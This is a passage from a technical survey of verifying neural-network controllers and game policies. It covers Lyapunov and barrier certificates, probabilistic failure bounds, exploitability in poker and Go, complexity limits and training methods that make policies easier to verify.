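where x(t) is the run that starts at x, measured from the equilibrium, and a and p are positive constants. The integral adds up the distance from the equilibrium over the whole run, and tanh squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. If the total is finite, W is below 1. If the run never converges, the total is infinite and W is 1. Under the theorem's conditions, the region of attraction is exactly the set where W < 1, so a network trained to approximate W also gives a running estimate of where the region ends.

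The first stage uses this estimate to choose training data. It takes one batch of states from inside the estimated region and another from where W is close to 1. Random sampling would mostly miss the region, because the one found for the cart-pole fills less than 1 per cent of the final box. The method also simulates runs from inside the region and enlarges the box to contain every state the converging runs pass through. The second stage is counterexample-guided learning.

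Li and colleagues tested the stages separately on the cart-pole and the planar drone. With the first stage alone, all the simulated runs converged for every trained policy, yet attacks found violations of every certificate. When the second stage was added, the attacks found no violations. Neither the second stage alone nor the two stages with random sampling passed any of the checks. The first-stage policies show that, in practice, a certificate can be refuted even when its policy seems to work.

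They also compared their regions with those from earlier methods, including CT-BaB. The figures are averages over five training runs:

| System | State variables | Largest earlier size | Two-stage size | Evidence for the two-stage region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | Proof in 3.6 s |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 24.1 | 122 | Proof in 3.8 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | Proof in 21 h |
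| Planar take-off and landing | 6 | 49.9 | 19,100 | Attacks found no violation |
| Planar drone | 6 | 44.5 | 6.6 million | Attacks found no violation |
| Ducted fan | 6 | – | 43,100 | Attacks found no violation |
| Full drone | 12 | – | 1.2 billion | Simulated runs converged |

Only the first three rows are proofs of the full condition. The most striking ratio, about 150,000 for the planar drone, compares a region tested only with attacks to one about the size of the region Shi and colleagues proved. Li and colleagues did prove a weaker result for this system by checking a ring from V = 0.2 to V = 0.20001, which took 58 hours. This shows that runs starting in the set V ≤ 0.2 never leave it, but not that they converge.

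The fixed box also explains part of the difference. The pendulum region is five times the area of the whole box that Shi and colleagues searched, so CT-BaB could not have matched that region without a larger box.

Proofs are harder in continuous time because the rate of change of V is the product of its gradient and the equations of motion, and linear relaxations bound products poorly. Li and colleagues added tighter relaxations for the derivatives of common activations to α,β-CROWN. They also let the verifier adjust c₁ and c₂ when it finds a violation near the edge of the ring, without repeating the finished parts of the proof. On six systems with two state variables, the verifier took 3 to 4 seconds, while dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours, and dReal returned no answer on the cart-pole.

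### Certificates designed for the verifier

Two methods from 2026 restrict the form of V to make it easier to check. Wei and colleagues limit the Lipschitz constant of the certificate network. This costs little in principle, because multiplying a Lyapunov function by a positive constant gives another Lyapunov function. In return, the limit yields bounds on the network's second and third derivatives, which make higher-order bounds possible. They measured how long the search takes to check the decrease condition with and without those bounds:

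| System | State variables | Lipschitz bound only | With higher-order bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.17 s | 0.71 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | More than 4 h | 13 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | More than 12 h | 9.5 h |

On the cart-pole, the search became at least a thousand times faster. On the pendulum, it became four times slower, because the simple bound was already good enough and computing derivatives takes time. On the robot arm, a second check, which verifies that the excluded ball lies inside the proved region, took 8 seconds instead of 5 hours.

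A proof may be fast because it covers only a small region. The cart-pole region here has a volume of about 0.5, compared with 1.35 for CT-BaB and 306 for the two-stage method, which took 21 hours. The three cart-pole models differ, for instance in their force limits, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods.

The tolerance of 10⁻⁶ that Wei and colleagues use also matters because, for the planar drone and the robot arm, they require V to fall at a rate of only 10⁻⁶ times the distance from the equilibrium. If a search stops because its gap is below the tolerance, V could still be rising very slowly at distances below 1. A search that ends with L ≥ 0 doesn't have this problem, but the published times don't distinguish these searches from those that stop at the tolerance.

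Ledesma Martin and Pauli make V positive by design. Their best certificate has the form V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where the network G can stretch or shrink distances only by factors between μ and ν. This guarantees

½μ²‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ ½ν²‖x‖²

whatever the weights are, so the verifier only needs to check that V falls. It does this with a mixed-integer solver, one cell of the state space at a time. When the original box passes, the method checks one square ring after another around it, without retraining, until a ring fails.

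They tested the method on two systems with two state variables each. On the pendulum, the structured certificate proved an average area of 821 after this expansion, compared with 324 for a simple quadratic V and 112 to 256 for the other networks. On path tracking, the quadratic proved a larger area, 55.8 against 24.2. Tightening the limits on G by reducing ν/μ from 4 to 2 raised the proved area on the pendulum from 558 to 1,511 in single training runs, but Ledesma Martin and Pauli warn that tighter limits can leave the network too inflexible to train.

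## Random environments and opponents

In the examples so far, a case x fixes the whole run, so each case either passes or fails. When the outcome also depends on chance, the same policy can succeed on one run and fail on the next from the same starting state. A search for the worst run would often return one in which every random event goes badly, however unlikely that is. The probability of failure is usually a more useful target, and branch-and-bound can compute lower and upper bounds on it.

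### An interval for the probability of failure

When cases come from a known probability distribution, the search can sort regions into proved safe, proved failing and undecided, as in the earlier map of failures, and then add up the probability in each group.

Suppose the regions proved safe hold 90 per cent of the probability, the regions proved failing hold 3 per cent, and the undecided ones hold 7 per cent. The failure probability is then at least 3 per cent and at most 10 per cent, because in the worst case everything undecided fails. Each further split can only narrow this interval. Raising the lower bound takes a whole region of failures, because a single counterexample in a continuous range has probability zero.

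Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, turn this idea into an algorithm. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and uses CROWN to bound many regions at a time. It processes the regions with the highest probability first, since settling those would narrow the interval most. They prove that, with suitable splitting rules, the interval shrinks to the true probability unless the margin is exactly 0 on a set of cases with positive probability.

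The algorithm splits inputs rather than neurons because it needs the probability of every region. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of each input's range. Splitting on a neuron produces regions with slanted sides, whose probabilities take much longer to compute. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits neurons anyway, to get tighter bounds on the probability.

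Boetius and colleagues measured how often three of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks violate one of the benchmark's properties when all five inputs are uniformly random. They used a desktop computer without a graphics processor. The exact rates come from an earlier tool, ProVe_SLR, which ran on more powerful hardware:

| Network | Exact rate | Time for exact rate | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour |
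|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% |
| 4,9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% |
| 5,8 | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% |

The intervals narrow slowly because the undecided regions lie along the border between passing and failing cases. With five inputs, that border has four dimensions, so halving the width of the boxes along it takes about 16 times as many boxes. The undecided probability should therefore shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the running time. Running for an hour instead of ten seconds, which is 360 times as long, should make the interval about 4.4 times narrower. The first network's interval narrowed by that factor, and the other two narrowed by factors of 5 and 16.

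Random sampling gives a much more precise estimate. A million random inputs would estimate the first network's rate to within about 0.02 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, and running a network this small a million times takes little computation. The certified interval is still 0.63 points wide after an hour, but it is certain to contain the true rate if the distribution is right and rounding errors don't matter. Boetius and colleagues leave rounding errors in the probabilities to later work. They also compared their method with a tool that gives an upper limit with 99.9 per cent confidence. In 13 of 36 cases, the certified limit was both tighter and faster to compute.

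The new method is much faster than earlier tools that also guarantee their answers. On 125 problems in which only two of the five inputs varied, it took 21 seconds on average, while SpaceScanner, an earlier tool, had taken 33 minutes per problem. The two tests used different reference inputs, because the originals aren't public, but SpaceScanner ran on better hardware. The number of inputs remains the main obstacle. On networks that predict people's incomes, the method solved every problem with up to seven inputs in under 30 minutes but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight.

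### Randomness at every step

In a closed loop, random events may occur at every step. Treating each one as another input would add at least 50 dimensions to a 50-step run, far too many for a search that splits boxes. The alternative is to replace the closed loop with a simpler, finite-state random model whose failure probability is at least as high as the real one.

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build such a model for policies whose actions sometimes misfire. In their tests, each action the policy chooses is executed twice by mistake with probability 0.2. Their method, MOSAIC, works as follows:

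1. Take a box of possible states and use branch-and-bound to cut it into pieces in which the policy always chooses the same action.
2. For each piece and each random outcome, use interval arithmetic to compute a box that contains every possible next state.
3. Repeat this for the new boxes until the time horizon. A box that touches a failure state counts as a failure.
4. Work backwards from the last step to get an upper bound on the failure probability of every box.

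MOSAIC uses branch-and-bound to separate the inputs where the policy picks a given action from those where it doesn't, rather than to find the lowest margin. It adds an output to the network that is negative where the policy picks the action and positive elsewhere. If the lower and upper bounds on this output have the same sign over a piece of the input space, that piece is finished. Otherwise, the search splits it.

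The result is a Markov decision process, a model in which choices and random events alternate. The choice is which piece of the box the real state lies in. Nobody knows that, so the calculation assumes the worst piece. Suppose that a box has two pieces. In one, the policy pushes left, which leads to a box with failure bound 0.01 if the action works normally and 0.3 if it happens twice. In the other, it pushes right, and the two bounds are 0 and 0.2. The pieces then have the bounds

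0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.068 and 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,

so the bound for the whole box is 0.068.

Bacci and Parker applied MOSAIC to a pendulum and a cart-pole, with policies of three layers of 64 neurons, and plotted bounds on the probability of failure within seven steps. The upper bound is exactly 0 in part of the pendulum's starting region, so such a failure is impossible from there. Splitting the other starting boxes enlarged this part. For the cart-pole, the bounds are close to 0 in large parts of the starting region. The calculation took about 50 minutes for the pendulum, whose model grew to about 225,000 states, and about 30 minutes for the cart-pole.

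Seven steps is very short for a cart-pole, which must balance for 500 decisions in the 2026 ARCH-COMP benchmark. Longer horizons need more states and loosen the bounds. If the model allows a failure with probability 0.01 at every step, the bound is 6.8 per cent after 7 steps, 39 per cent after 50 and 99 per cent after 500. The bound can grow this way even if the real policy never fails, because the model can include the worst piece at every step when no single real run passes through all of those pieces.

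An upper bound alone doesn't show how close it is to the true failure probability. For a single starting state, the exact failure probability is easy to compute over a short horizon. With two possible outcomes per step, seven steps give only 2⁷ = 128 sequences to run. The result is a lower bound on the failure probability from the worst starting state, so it would serve as the incumbent. Bacci and Parker mention lower bounds only as future work.

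### Policies that choose at random

Many learned policies are random themselves. The network gives each action a score, and the policy picks actions with probabilities that depend on these scores. These probabilities vary across a box, so however the box is cut, the policy's behavior still varies within each piece.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities. It finds the range of each action's score with a mixed-integer solver and converts these ranges into ranges of probabilities. The search keeps splitting a region until no action's probability varies within it by more than a chosen amount.

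The backward calculation then has to use the worst probabilities too. Suppose the policy brakes with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and otherwise accelerates, and the failure bounds after these actions are 0.05 and 0.4. The worst case is a braking probability of 0.5, which gives 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.225. If the true braking probability is 0.7 everywhere in the region, the bound should be only 0.155.

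Their cruise-control benchmark has simpler dynamics than the braking car. The lead car drives at a constant 28 m/s, the ego car starts 3 to 10 metres behind it at 26 to 32 m/s, and a failure is a collision. The table gives upper bounds on the failure probability. "Merging" means the tool reuses an earlier region when it already contains the new one, which saves time but loosens the bound. Octagons, unlike boxes, can have diagonal sides.

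| Benchmark | Steps | Regions | Permitted spread | Merging | Upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 7 | Boxes | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.5 | Yes | 0.12 | 30 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | Yes | 0.078 | 60 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Boxes | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 min |
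| Bouncing ball | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 33 min |
| Pendulum | 6 | Boxes | 0.5 | Yes | 0.057 | 71 min |

All four cruise-control rows describe the same policy, so at least 95 per cent of the first bound is error from the method. The error is even clearer for the bouncing ball, where the policy never fails within 20 steps but the model made of boxes allows a failure probability of 63 per cent. The remaining 0.031 for cruise control and 0.057 for the pendulum may also be largely error. The horizons are typically the longest the tool could handle in three hours.

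### Probability bounds from a barrier function

A barrier function can remove the need to follow the run step by step, with or without randomness. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, train a network B that is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and doesn't rise on average from one step to the next while the system is safe. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from the start s₀ is then at most B(s₀).

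This holds because, if each run is stopped when it first becomes unsafe, the average of B over all runs never exceeds its starting value, B(s₀). B is at least 1 when a failed run stops and at least 0 in every other run, so the share of failed runs can't exceed B(s₀). If B(s₀) = 0.05, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 95 per cent.

Such a function may not exist, because many systems eventually fail under constant noise. A weaker condition allows the average of B to rise by up to c per step, and the probability of failure within T steps is then at most B(s₀) + cT. With B(s₀) = 0.02 and c = 0.001, this bound is 2.7 per cent after 7 steps and 52 per cent after 500, and it reaches 100 per cent at 980. Zhi and colleagues also give a bound that levels off over time and becomes tighter than the first as the horizon grows. Other functions of this kind give a lower bound on the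 failure probability, so the upper and lower bounds together form an interval.

They tested the method on policies that receive noisy observations. For the cart-pole, they proved that no run fails when the noise in each observed value is at most 0.01. With noise of up to 0.03, 207 simulated runs failed, so they computed bounds on the probability of failure instead. Training and checking the functions for the cart-pole took about 39 minutes for one end of the interval and 48 for the other, with no limit on the number of steps. The published intervals contain the simulated failure rates, but each interval is an average over 10,000 random starting states. A user who needs a guarantee for the worst start would have to bound B over the whole starting set.

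### The worst opponent is a best response

The worst-case choices in a Markov decision process act like an opponent's moves. An opponent in a game can also react to what the policy does, so its strategy must specify a move for every situation it may meet. A strategy that wins the most against a fixed policy is called a best response. The policy's exploitability is how much more a best response wins than the opponent would win if both sides played perfectly.

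Rock-paper-scissors shows the calculation. Suppose that the policy plays rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each, and that a win is worth 1 and a loss −1:

| Opponent's move | Wins | Loses | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Paper | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Scissors | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Perfect play gives each side 0, so the exploitability is 0.1, and paper is the best response. We don't need to check random mixtures of moves, since an average of the three gains can't exceed the largest. A search that tries only rock reports 0, which is a valid lower bound on the exploitability but makes the policy look perfect. Proving that the exploitability is no more than 0.1 requires showing that no other move gains more than paper does.

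In a longer game, the calculation works backwards from the end and picks the opponent's best move at each decision point. Hidden cards complicate this because the opponent must make the same move in every situation that looks the same to it. The calculation therefore weights each hand the agent might hold by the probability that the agent's policy would have made the moves seen so far with that hand.

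### Exact results in poker

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and a limit on the number of raises. It has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, which is close to the most a computer can go through one by one. Treating hands that differ only in their suits as the same reduces this to about 10¹³. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) made calculating a best response in this game practical in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*. Their method goes through the public cards and bets once and evaluates all the private hands together, which cut the time to about a day on a cluster of computers.

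Poker researchers measure exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. A player who always folds loses half a big blind or a whole one, depending on the seat, for an average of 750. The exploitability of Hyperborean, a strong University of Alberta program that competed in 2010, was calculated exactly, at about 135. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) describes a program, Cepheus, with an exploitability of 0.986. No opponent can win more than that from Cepheus on average. This bound is tight and needed no relaxation, because the calculation covers the whole game.

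No-limit hold'em allows bets of any size up to a player's whole stack, and the version used in computer competitions has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. It is infeasible to enumerate them all or to compute an exact best response to a policy that plays the full game.

### Opponents that give only lower bounds

Local best response, which Lisý and Bowling introduced in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2017), replaces the full calculation with a short-sighted one. It tracks how likely the policy is to hold each hand. At every decision it considers a few bet sizes and picks the move that would win the most if nobody bet again. Because this strategy can actually be played against the policy, its average winnings are a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, apart from sampling error.

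Local best response gave high lower bounds on the exploitability of leading competition programs. They lost over three big blinds per hand to it, four times as much as they would have lost by folding every hand. DeepStack, a program that re-solves part of the game before each decision, beat local best response by a wide margin. That is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the earlier programs' weaknesses, but it doesn't improve the lower bound on its exploitability, which was already known to be at least 0 because a best response always does at least as well as perfect play.

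A learned exploiter is an adversary trained to win as much as possible from one fixed policy. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers et al.) combines this training with tree search and applies it to several games. Learned exploiters can find long-term plans that local best response misses, and they don't need expert knowledge of the game. The amount they win is only a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. If training stops improving, the exploiter may have found the best response, or it may be stuck on a weaker strategy.

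### The Go adversaries

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it doesn't play Go well in general. It leads KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, and KataGo fails to detect that the ring is in danger until it is too late. A strong human player learned the strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

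If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, an opponent that wins 97 per cent of its games gains 0.94 on average, and no opponent can gain more than 1. This result therefore almost determined the worst case for this version of KataGo without any certified search. But it did not show how many other ways there were to beat KataGo, which became the important question once people tried to repair the weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was the work of KataGo's developers, who had added positions with rings of stones to its training data. The second was repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and the third was a different network architecture, a vision transformer. Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, winning 91 per cent of games against the first. Most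 of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the ring.

An upper bound on a Go program's remaining exploitability would have to cover every reply to every move the program might make. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so the exact method that worked for limit hold'em is even less feasible for Go than for no-limit poker. A defender can train the program against each new adversary, but when an attack fails, the true exploitability could still be anywhere between the best known lower bound and the maximum.

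## Why bounds on neural policies are loose, and how training can tighten them

Go is too large for certified search, but bounds can also be poor on very small problems. Interval propagation gave a lower bound of −0.5 for the two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), whose true minimum between −1 and 1 is 0. Two neurons in a different arrangement compute exactly the same function:

f(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x)).

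The inner neuron's output lies in [0, 1], so the outer neuron's input lies in [−0.5, 0.5], its output in [0, 0.5], and f in [0, 0.5]. The interval bound is now exact. Both neurons are still unstable and the function hasn't changed, so the earlier error came entirely from the choice of weights. Training sets the weights, so it can favour ones that a verifier can bound tightly. But some of the difficulty remains whatever the weights are.

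### What the complexity results rule out

Deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a given kind of output somewhere in a box of inputs is NP-complete. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark, SAT ReLU, that uses this result to build test cases from 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause looks like "a or not b or c". Every known method for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

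The benchmark's networks have one input per variable and a single hidden layer, with one neuron per clause and two per variable. One construction with these numbers works as follows. The neuron for the clause above is

ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c),

which is 1 if all three parts of the clause are false and 0 if any is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only when every clause holds. The inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the second output adds up ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) over all the variables. This is the distance from a to the nearer of 0 and 1, and the sum is 0 only if every variable is properly true or false. The network can therefore give a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

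The theorem describes the hardest networks of each size, so it doesn't establish how hard any particular network is to verify. Training may produce much easier ones. Tools prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks in about a second, although those networks have 300 neurons and are of the type the theorem covers.

Proofs of safety are harder to come by than counterexamples. A failing input is short, and anyone can check it by running the network once, but a proof that no such input exists may have to be very long. Unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most researchers believe they are not, some safe networks have no short proof of any kind, so no relaxation or splitting rule could make the search quick on every safe network.

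Removing the time limit makes the problem even harder. If a ReLU policy acts in an environment where each next state is a piecewise-linear function of the current state and the action, with a limited number of possible outcomes per step, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it ever reaches a bad state. This is because a real number can store an unlimited string of digits, and piecewise-linear steps can read and change those digits. Such systems can therefore simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops.

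With a fixed number of steps, the problem becomes decidable again, because a tool can write out the whole run as a mixed-integer program. But when the environment can branch, checking requirements over a fixed number of steps is still at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Without a step limit, no method is guaranteed to settle every case, though a barrier function may still prove that a particular policy is safe forever.

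### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) examined how much of the looseness comes from relaxing each neuron separately. It showed that the linear relaxations then in use all belong to one family, so none could give tighter bounds than the best member of that family. The researchers computed this best relaxation exactly for networks that classify digits and small colour images, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The best relaxation did not significantly narrow the gap between the bounds from faster methods and the failures that gradient attacks could find.

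The results of BaB-Attack suggest that this gap comes from weak bounds rather than weak attacks, at least for similar classifiers. It found failures on fewer than 3 per cent of the images that had neither a proof nor a known failure.

The larger of two numbers shows where a single-neuron relaxation fails. For inputs p and q between 0 and 1,

max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q).

The neuron's input lies in [−1, 1], so the upper side of its triangle is (p − q + 1)/2. The relaxed output is then at most (p + q + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at p = q = 1, although the true maximum is 1. The triangle uses only the difference p − q, and an inequality that uses q separately removes the error. Since p is at most 1, the neuron's output is at most 1 − q, so the total can't exceed q + (1 − q) = 1.

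Rearranging the neurons made the interval bound exact in the opening example, but this doesn't always work. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that even the tightest single-neuron relaxation can't be exact for some simple functions of several inputs, such as the maximum of two numbers, however a ReLU network computes them. For functions of one input, they found that tighter relaxations can handle a larger class exactly. Mao, Zhang and Vechev later studied relaxations that cover several neurons together. These aren't exact for every network either, but adding suitable neurons to the network can make them exact.

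Interval propagation has stricter limits. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification about those points that interval propagation can't prove. But the same researchers had earlier proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020) that for any continuous function and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and whose interval bounds are also accurate to within that tolerance. The two theorems are compatible because the first concerns exact proofs and the second allows a small error. The approximation theorem doesn't guarantee that the network is small or that training will find it.

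### Where the error comes from in practice

The number of unstable neurons matters more than the number of neurons. The ReluSplitter benchmark tests this directly by making stable neurons unstable without changing what the network computes. Suppose that a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always on, its output is z, and a relaxation represents it exactly. The expression

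ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

also equals z, but it uses two neurons that are both unstable. At z = 2, their triangles allow any total from 1.5 to 2.5. Kaulen and colleagues report that the rewritten networks got three times the original time limit, and all but one of the tools still left most of the benchmark unsolved.

In CLIPPER's tests, however, most of the error came from the equations of motion rather than the neurons. *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) lists as factors the number of state variables, the complexity of the environment, and the network's size, weights and activation function. It also reports that two policies for the same system can give very different results even when only their weights differ.

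The error is harder to remove when a policy has many inputs, because splitting every input range is practical only for a small number of inputs. Errors also build up over a long run. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives evidence of this for a drone that flies in a vertical plane among moving obstacles. The researchers trained policies with six existing methods for safe reinforcement learning and divided the starting set into regions. For five of the six policies, the verifier could not prove any region safe for 50 steps. Yet in simulations from ten million random starts, each of these five policies stayed safe for 50 steps more than 99 per cent of the time. Unless the rare failures were spread over every region, most of the missing proofs must be due to loose bounds.

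A short proved horizon can also reflect real failures. On a lane-following task, for the policy from one of the existing methods, the verifier proved 99.8 per cent of the regions safe for 80 steps but could prove the whole starting set safe for only seven steps. Sampling found a few starts from which this policy fails, so no verifier could have proved the whole set safe for the full run.

Bounds can also be loose when a policy chooses from a list of actions. Such a policy usually scores each action and takes the one with the highest score, an operation called argmax. If the bounds show that one action scores highest everywhere in a region, the action is known and its exact score doesn't matter. Otherwise, the tool has to allow for two or more actions. Suppose a robot at position 0 may move to −1 or to 1. A box around both outcomes also contains 0, which neither action reaches, and the next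 step starts from that larger set. Following the two outcomes separately avoids this but may double the number of sets at every step, giving up to 1,024 after ten steps.

Tools handle this in different ways for VerticalCAS, an aircraft policy that chooses among nine advisories. CROWN-Reach checks at every step that only one advisory is possible. CORA and JuliaReach had no built-in way to handle the benchmark, so both teams wrote special algorithms for it, according to Sasaki and colleagues. A policy of this kind also has no Lipschitz constant where its choice changes, because an arbitrarily small change in the state can switch it to a completely different action.

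### Training on boxes instead of points

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to improve the network's output at individual points. Interval-based training, which Gowal and colleagues developed for classifiers, also computes the bounds on the output over a small box around each point. It then forms the worst outputs that those bounds allow, with the lowest possible score for the correct answer and the highest possible scores for the others. The training loss is a weighted sum,

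κ · (loss at the point) + (1 − κ) · (loss at the worst outputs in the bounds).

The interval calculation uses only simple operations, so the same gradient steps that improve the output can also tighten the bounds. Training starts with tiny boxes and κ = 1, then gradually enlarges the boxes and lowers κ, because starting with full-sized boxes would make the bounds so wide that the loss would give little guidance.

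A layer with weights W turns an input radius r into |W|r, so large weights widen the range even when their effects would cancel in the real network. This training can reduce the loss by making weights smaller, avoiding such cancellations, or moving neurons away from the point where they switch on. All of these restrict the functions that the network can easily represent, so tighter bounds may come with worse performance.

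Set-based reinforcement learning applies the same idea to policies. Instead of a single observed state, it uses a set of states around it, and it updates the weights according to what the policy does over the whole set. The navigation benchmark in the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition compares this with ordinary reinforcement learning. Two policies steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal in six seconds. Both have two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs and face the same starting set and specification, so the training method is the main difference between them:

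| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Proof in 411.6 s, with recursive splitting | Proof in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Proof in 134.9 s, with 640 boxes | Proof in 22.5 s, with 25 boxes |
| JuliaReach | No proof | Proof in 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result | Proof in 32.6 s, with 225 boxes |

CORA was about 180 times as fast on the policy trained with sets, while CROWN-Reach was 6 times as fast. CORA may have gained more because it computes with zonotopes, and its developers' version of set-based training trains policies to give small zonotopes. But the other tools benefited too, so the policy must be easier to verify in general.

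The comparison has only one policy per training method, and two policies trained the same way can also differ in how easy they are to verify. Sasaki and colleagues report a large reduction in verification time but no reward figures for either policy, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the robot takes slower or less direct routes under the policy that is faster to verify.

### Training for a longer proof

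Wu and colleagues measured both verified safety and reward. Their method, verified safe reinforcement learning (VSRL), trains a policy so that a verifier can prove it safe for a chosen number of steps, K. They approximate the equations of motion with a ReLU network, so that the policy and environment together form one ReLU network that α,β-CROWN can bound directly.

Training starts with a short horizon and lengthens it in stages. The loss combines the reward with penalties for unsafe simulated runs and for unsafe values inside the certified bounds. A proof for K steps must cover every earlier step, so improving the last step at the expense of the others would not help. The method therefore keeps a list of starting regions that failed or nearly failed at any stage and continues to train on them.

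Training over long horizons also uses too much memory, because computing gradients requires storing the whole unrolled calculation. Wu and colleagues divide the horizon into phases and use the bounds at the end of one phase as the starting box for the next. With a horizon of 50 steps and phases of 10, for example, the gradient calculation would cover only steps 41 to 50. Starting again from a box discards the relations between state variables, which usually loosens later bounds. But the loss penalises the resulting error, so training favours policies for which this error is small.

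If some starting regions still lack a proof at the end, the method groups them by the requirement that the bounds violate, such as avoiding a particular obstacle. It trains a separate copy of the policy for each group and repeats this until every region has a policy with a proof. When the system runs, it looks up the policy for its starting state and uses it throughout. The table compares VSRL with the best of the six existing methods, chosen separately for the proof and for the reward. A dash means that Wu and colleagues don't give the number of policies:

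| Task | State variables | Policies | Steps proved, VSRL | Steps proved, best other | Reward, VSRL | Reward, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 1 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 2 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Planar drone, fixed obstacles | 6 | 4 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Planar drone, moving obstacles | 6 | 2 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Full drone, fixed obstacles | 12 | – | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

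VSRL's proved horizons are about four to ten times as long as those of the best alternative. Tighter bounds explain only part of the gain. Some of the other policies really are unsafe from part of the starting set, so VSRL also had to make the behaviour safer.

On lane following, the reward is 44 per cent lower than the best alternative's, a large loss on a task where every method was safe from more than 99.9 per cent of the sampled starts. Wu and colleagues describe the reward on the other four tasks as comparable or better, which is fair for the vehicle task and for the planar drone with fixed obstacles. On the full drone, the reward is 16 per cent lower. That difference is about four standard errors if the ten test episodes are independent, so it probably isn't due to chance. But the policy with the higher reward was unsafe from about 12 per cent of the sampled starts, and some of its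 extra reward may come from taking risks.

An episode lasts 500 steps, so the proofs cover 16 per cent of it for lane following and only 3 per cent for the full drone. No failures occurred in ten million simulated 500-step runs per task, which is strong evidence but doesn't extend the proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a proof for K steps is weaker than a proof that the system never leaves a safe set. CT-BaB also trains on bounds, but for certificates that have no time limit.

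### Policies that a tool can read exactly

Tian and colleagues take a different approach and change the form of the policy so that the verifier doesn't need to relax it. They divide the state space into a grid of boxes. A network takes in the limits of the box that contains the current state, and returns the coefficients of a linear formula for the action. With two state variables the formula is

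action = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂.

The coefficients are the same everywhere in a box, so after training, a tool can run the network once for each box, write down the formulas and discard the network. The result is a set of linear rules, which ordinary verification tools for physical systems can use directly. Only the equations of motion still need to be relaxed.

In their small example, the grid has four boxes that meet at (0, 0). The four formulas give actions between −0.17 and −0.30 there, so the policy's action jumps slightly as the state crosses from one box into another. When a set of possible states covers several boxes, the tool has to follow several formulas, much as it has to follow several actions after an argmax.

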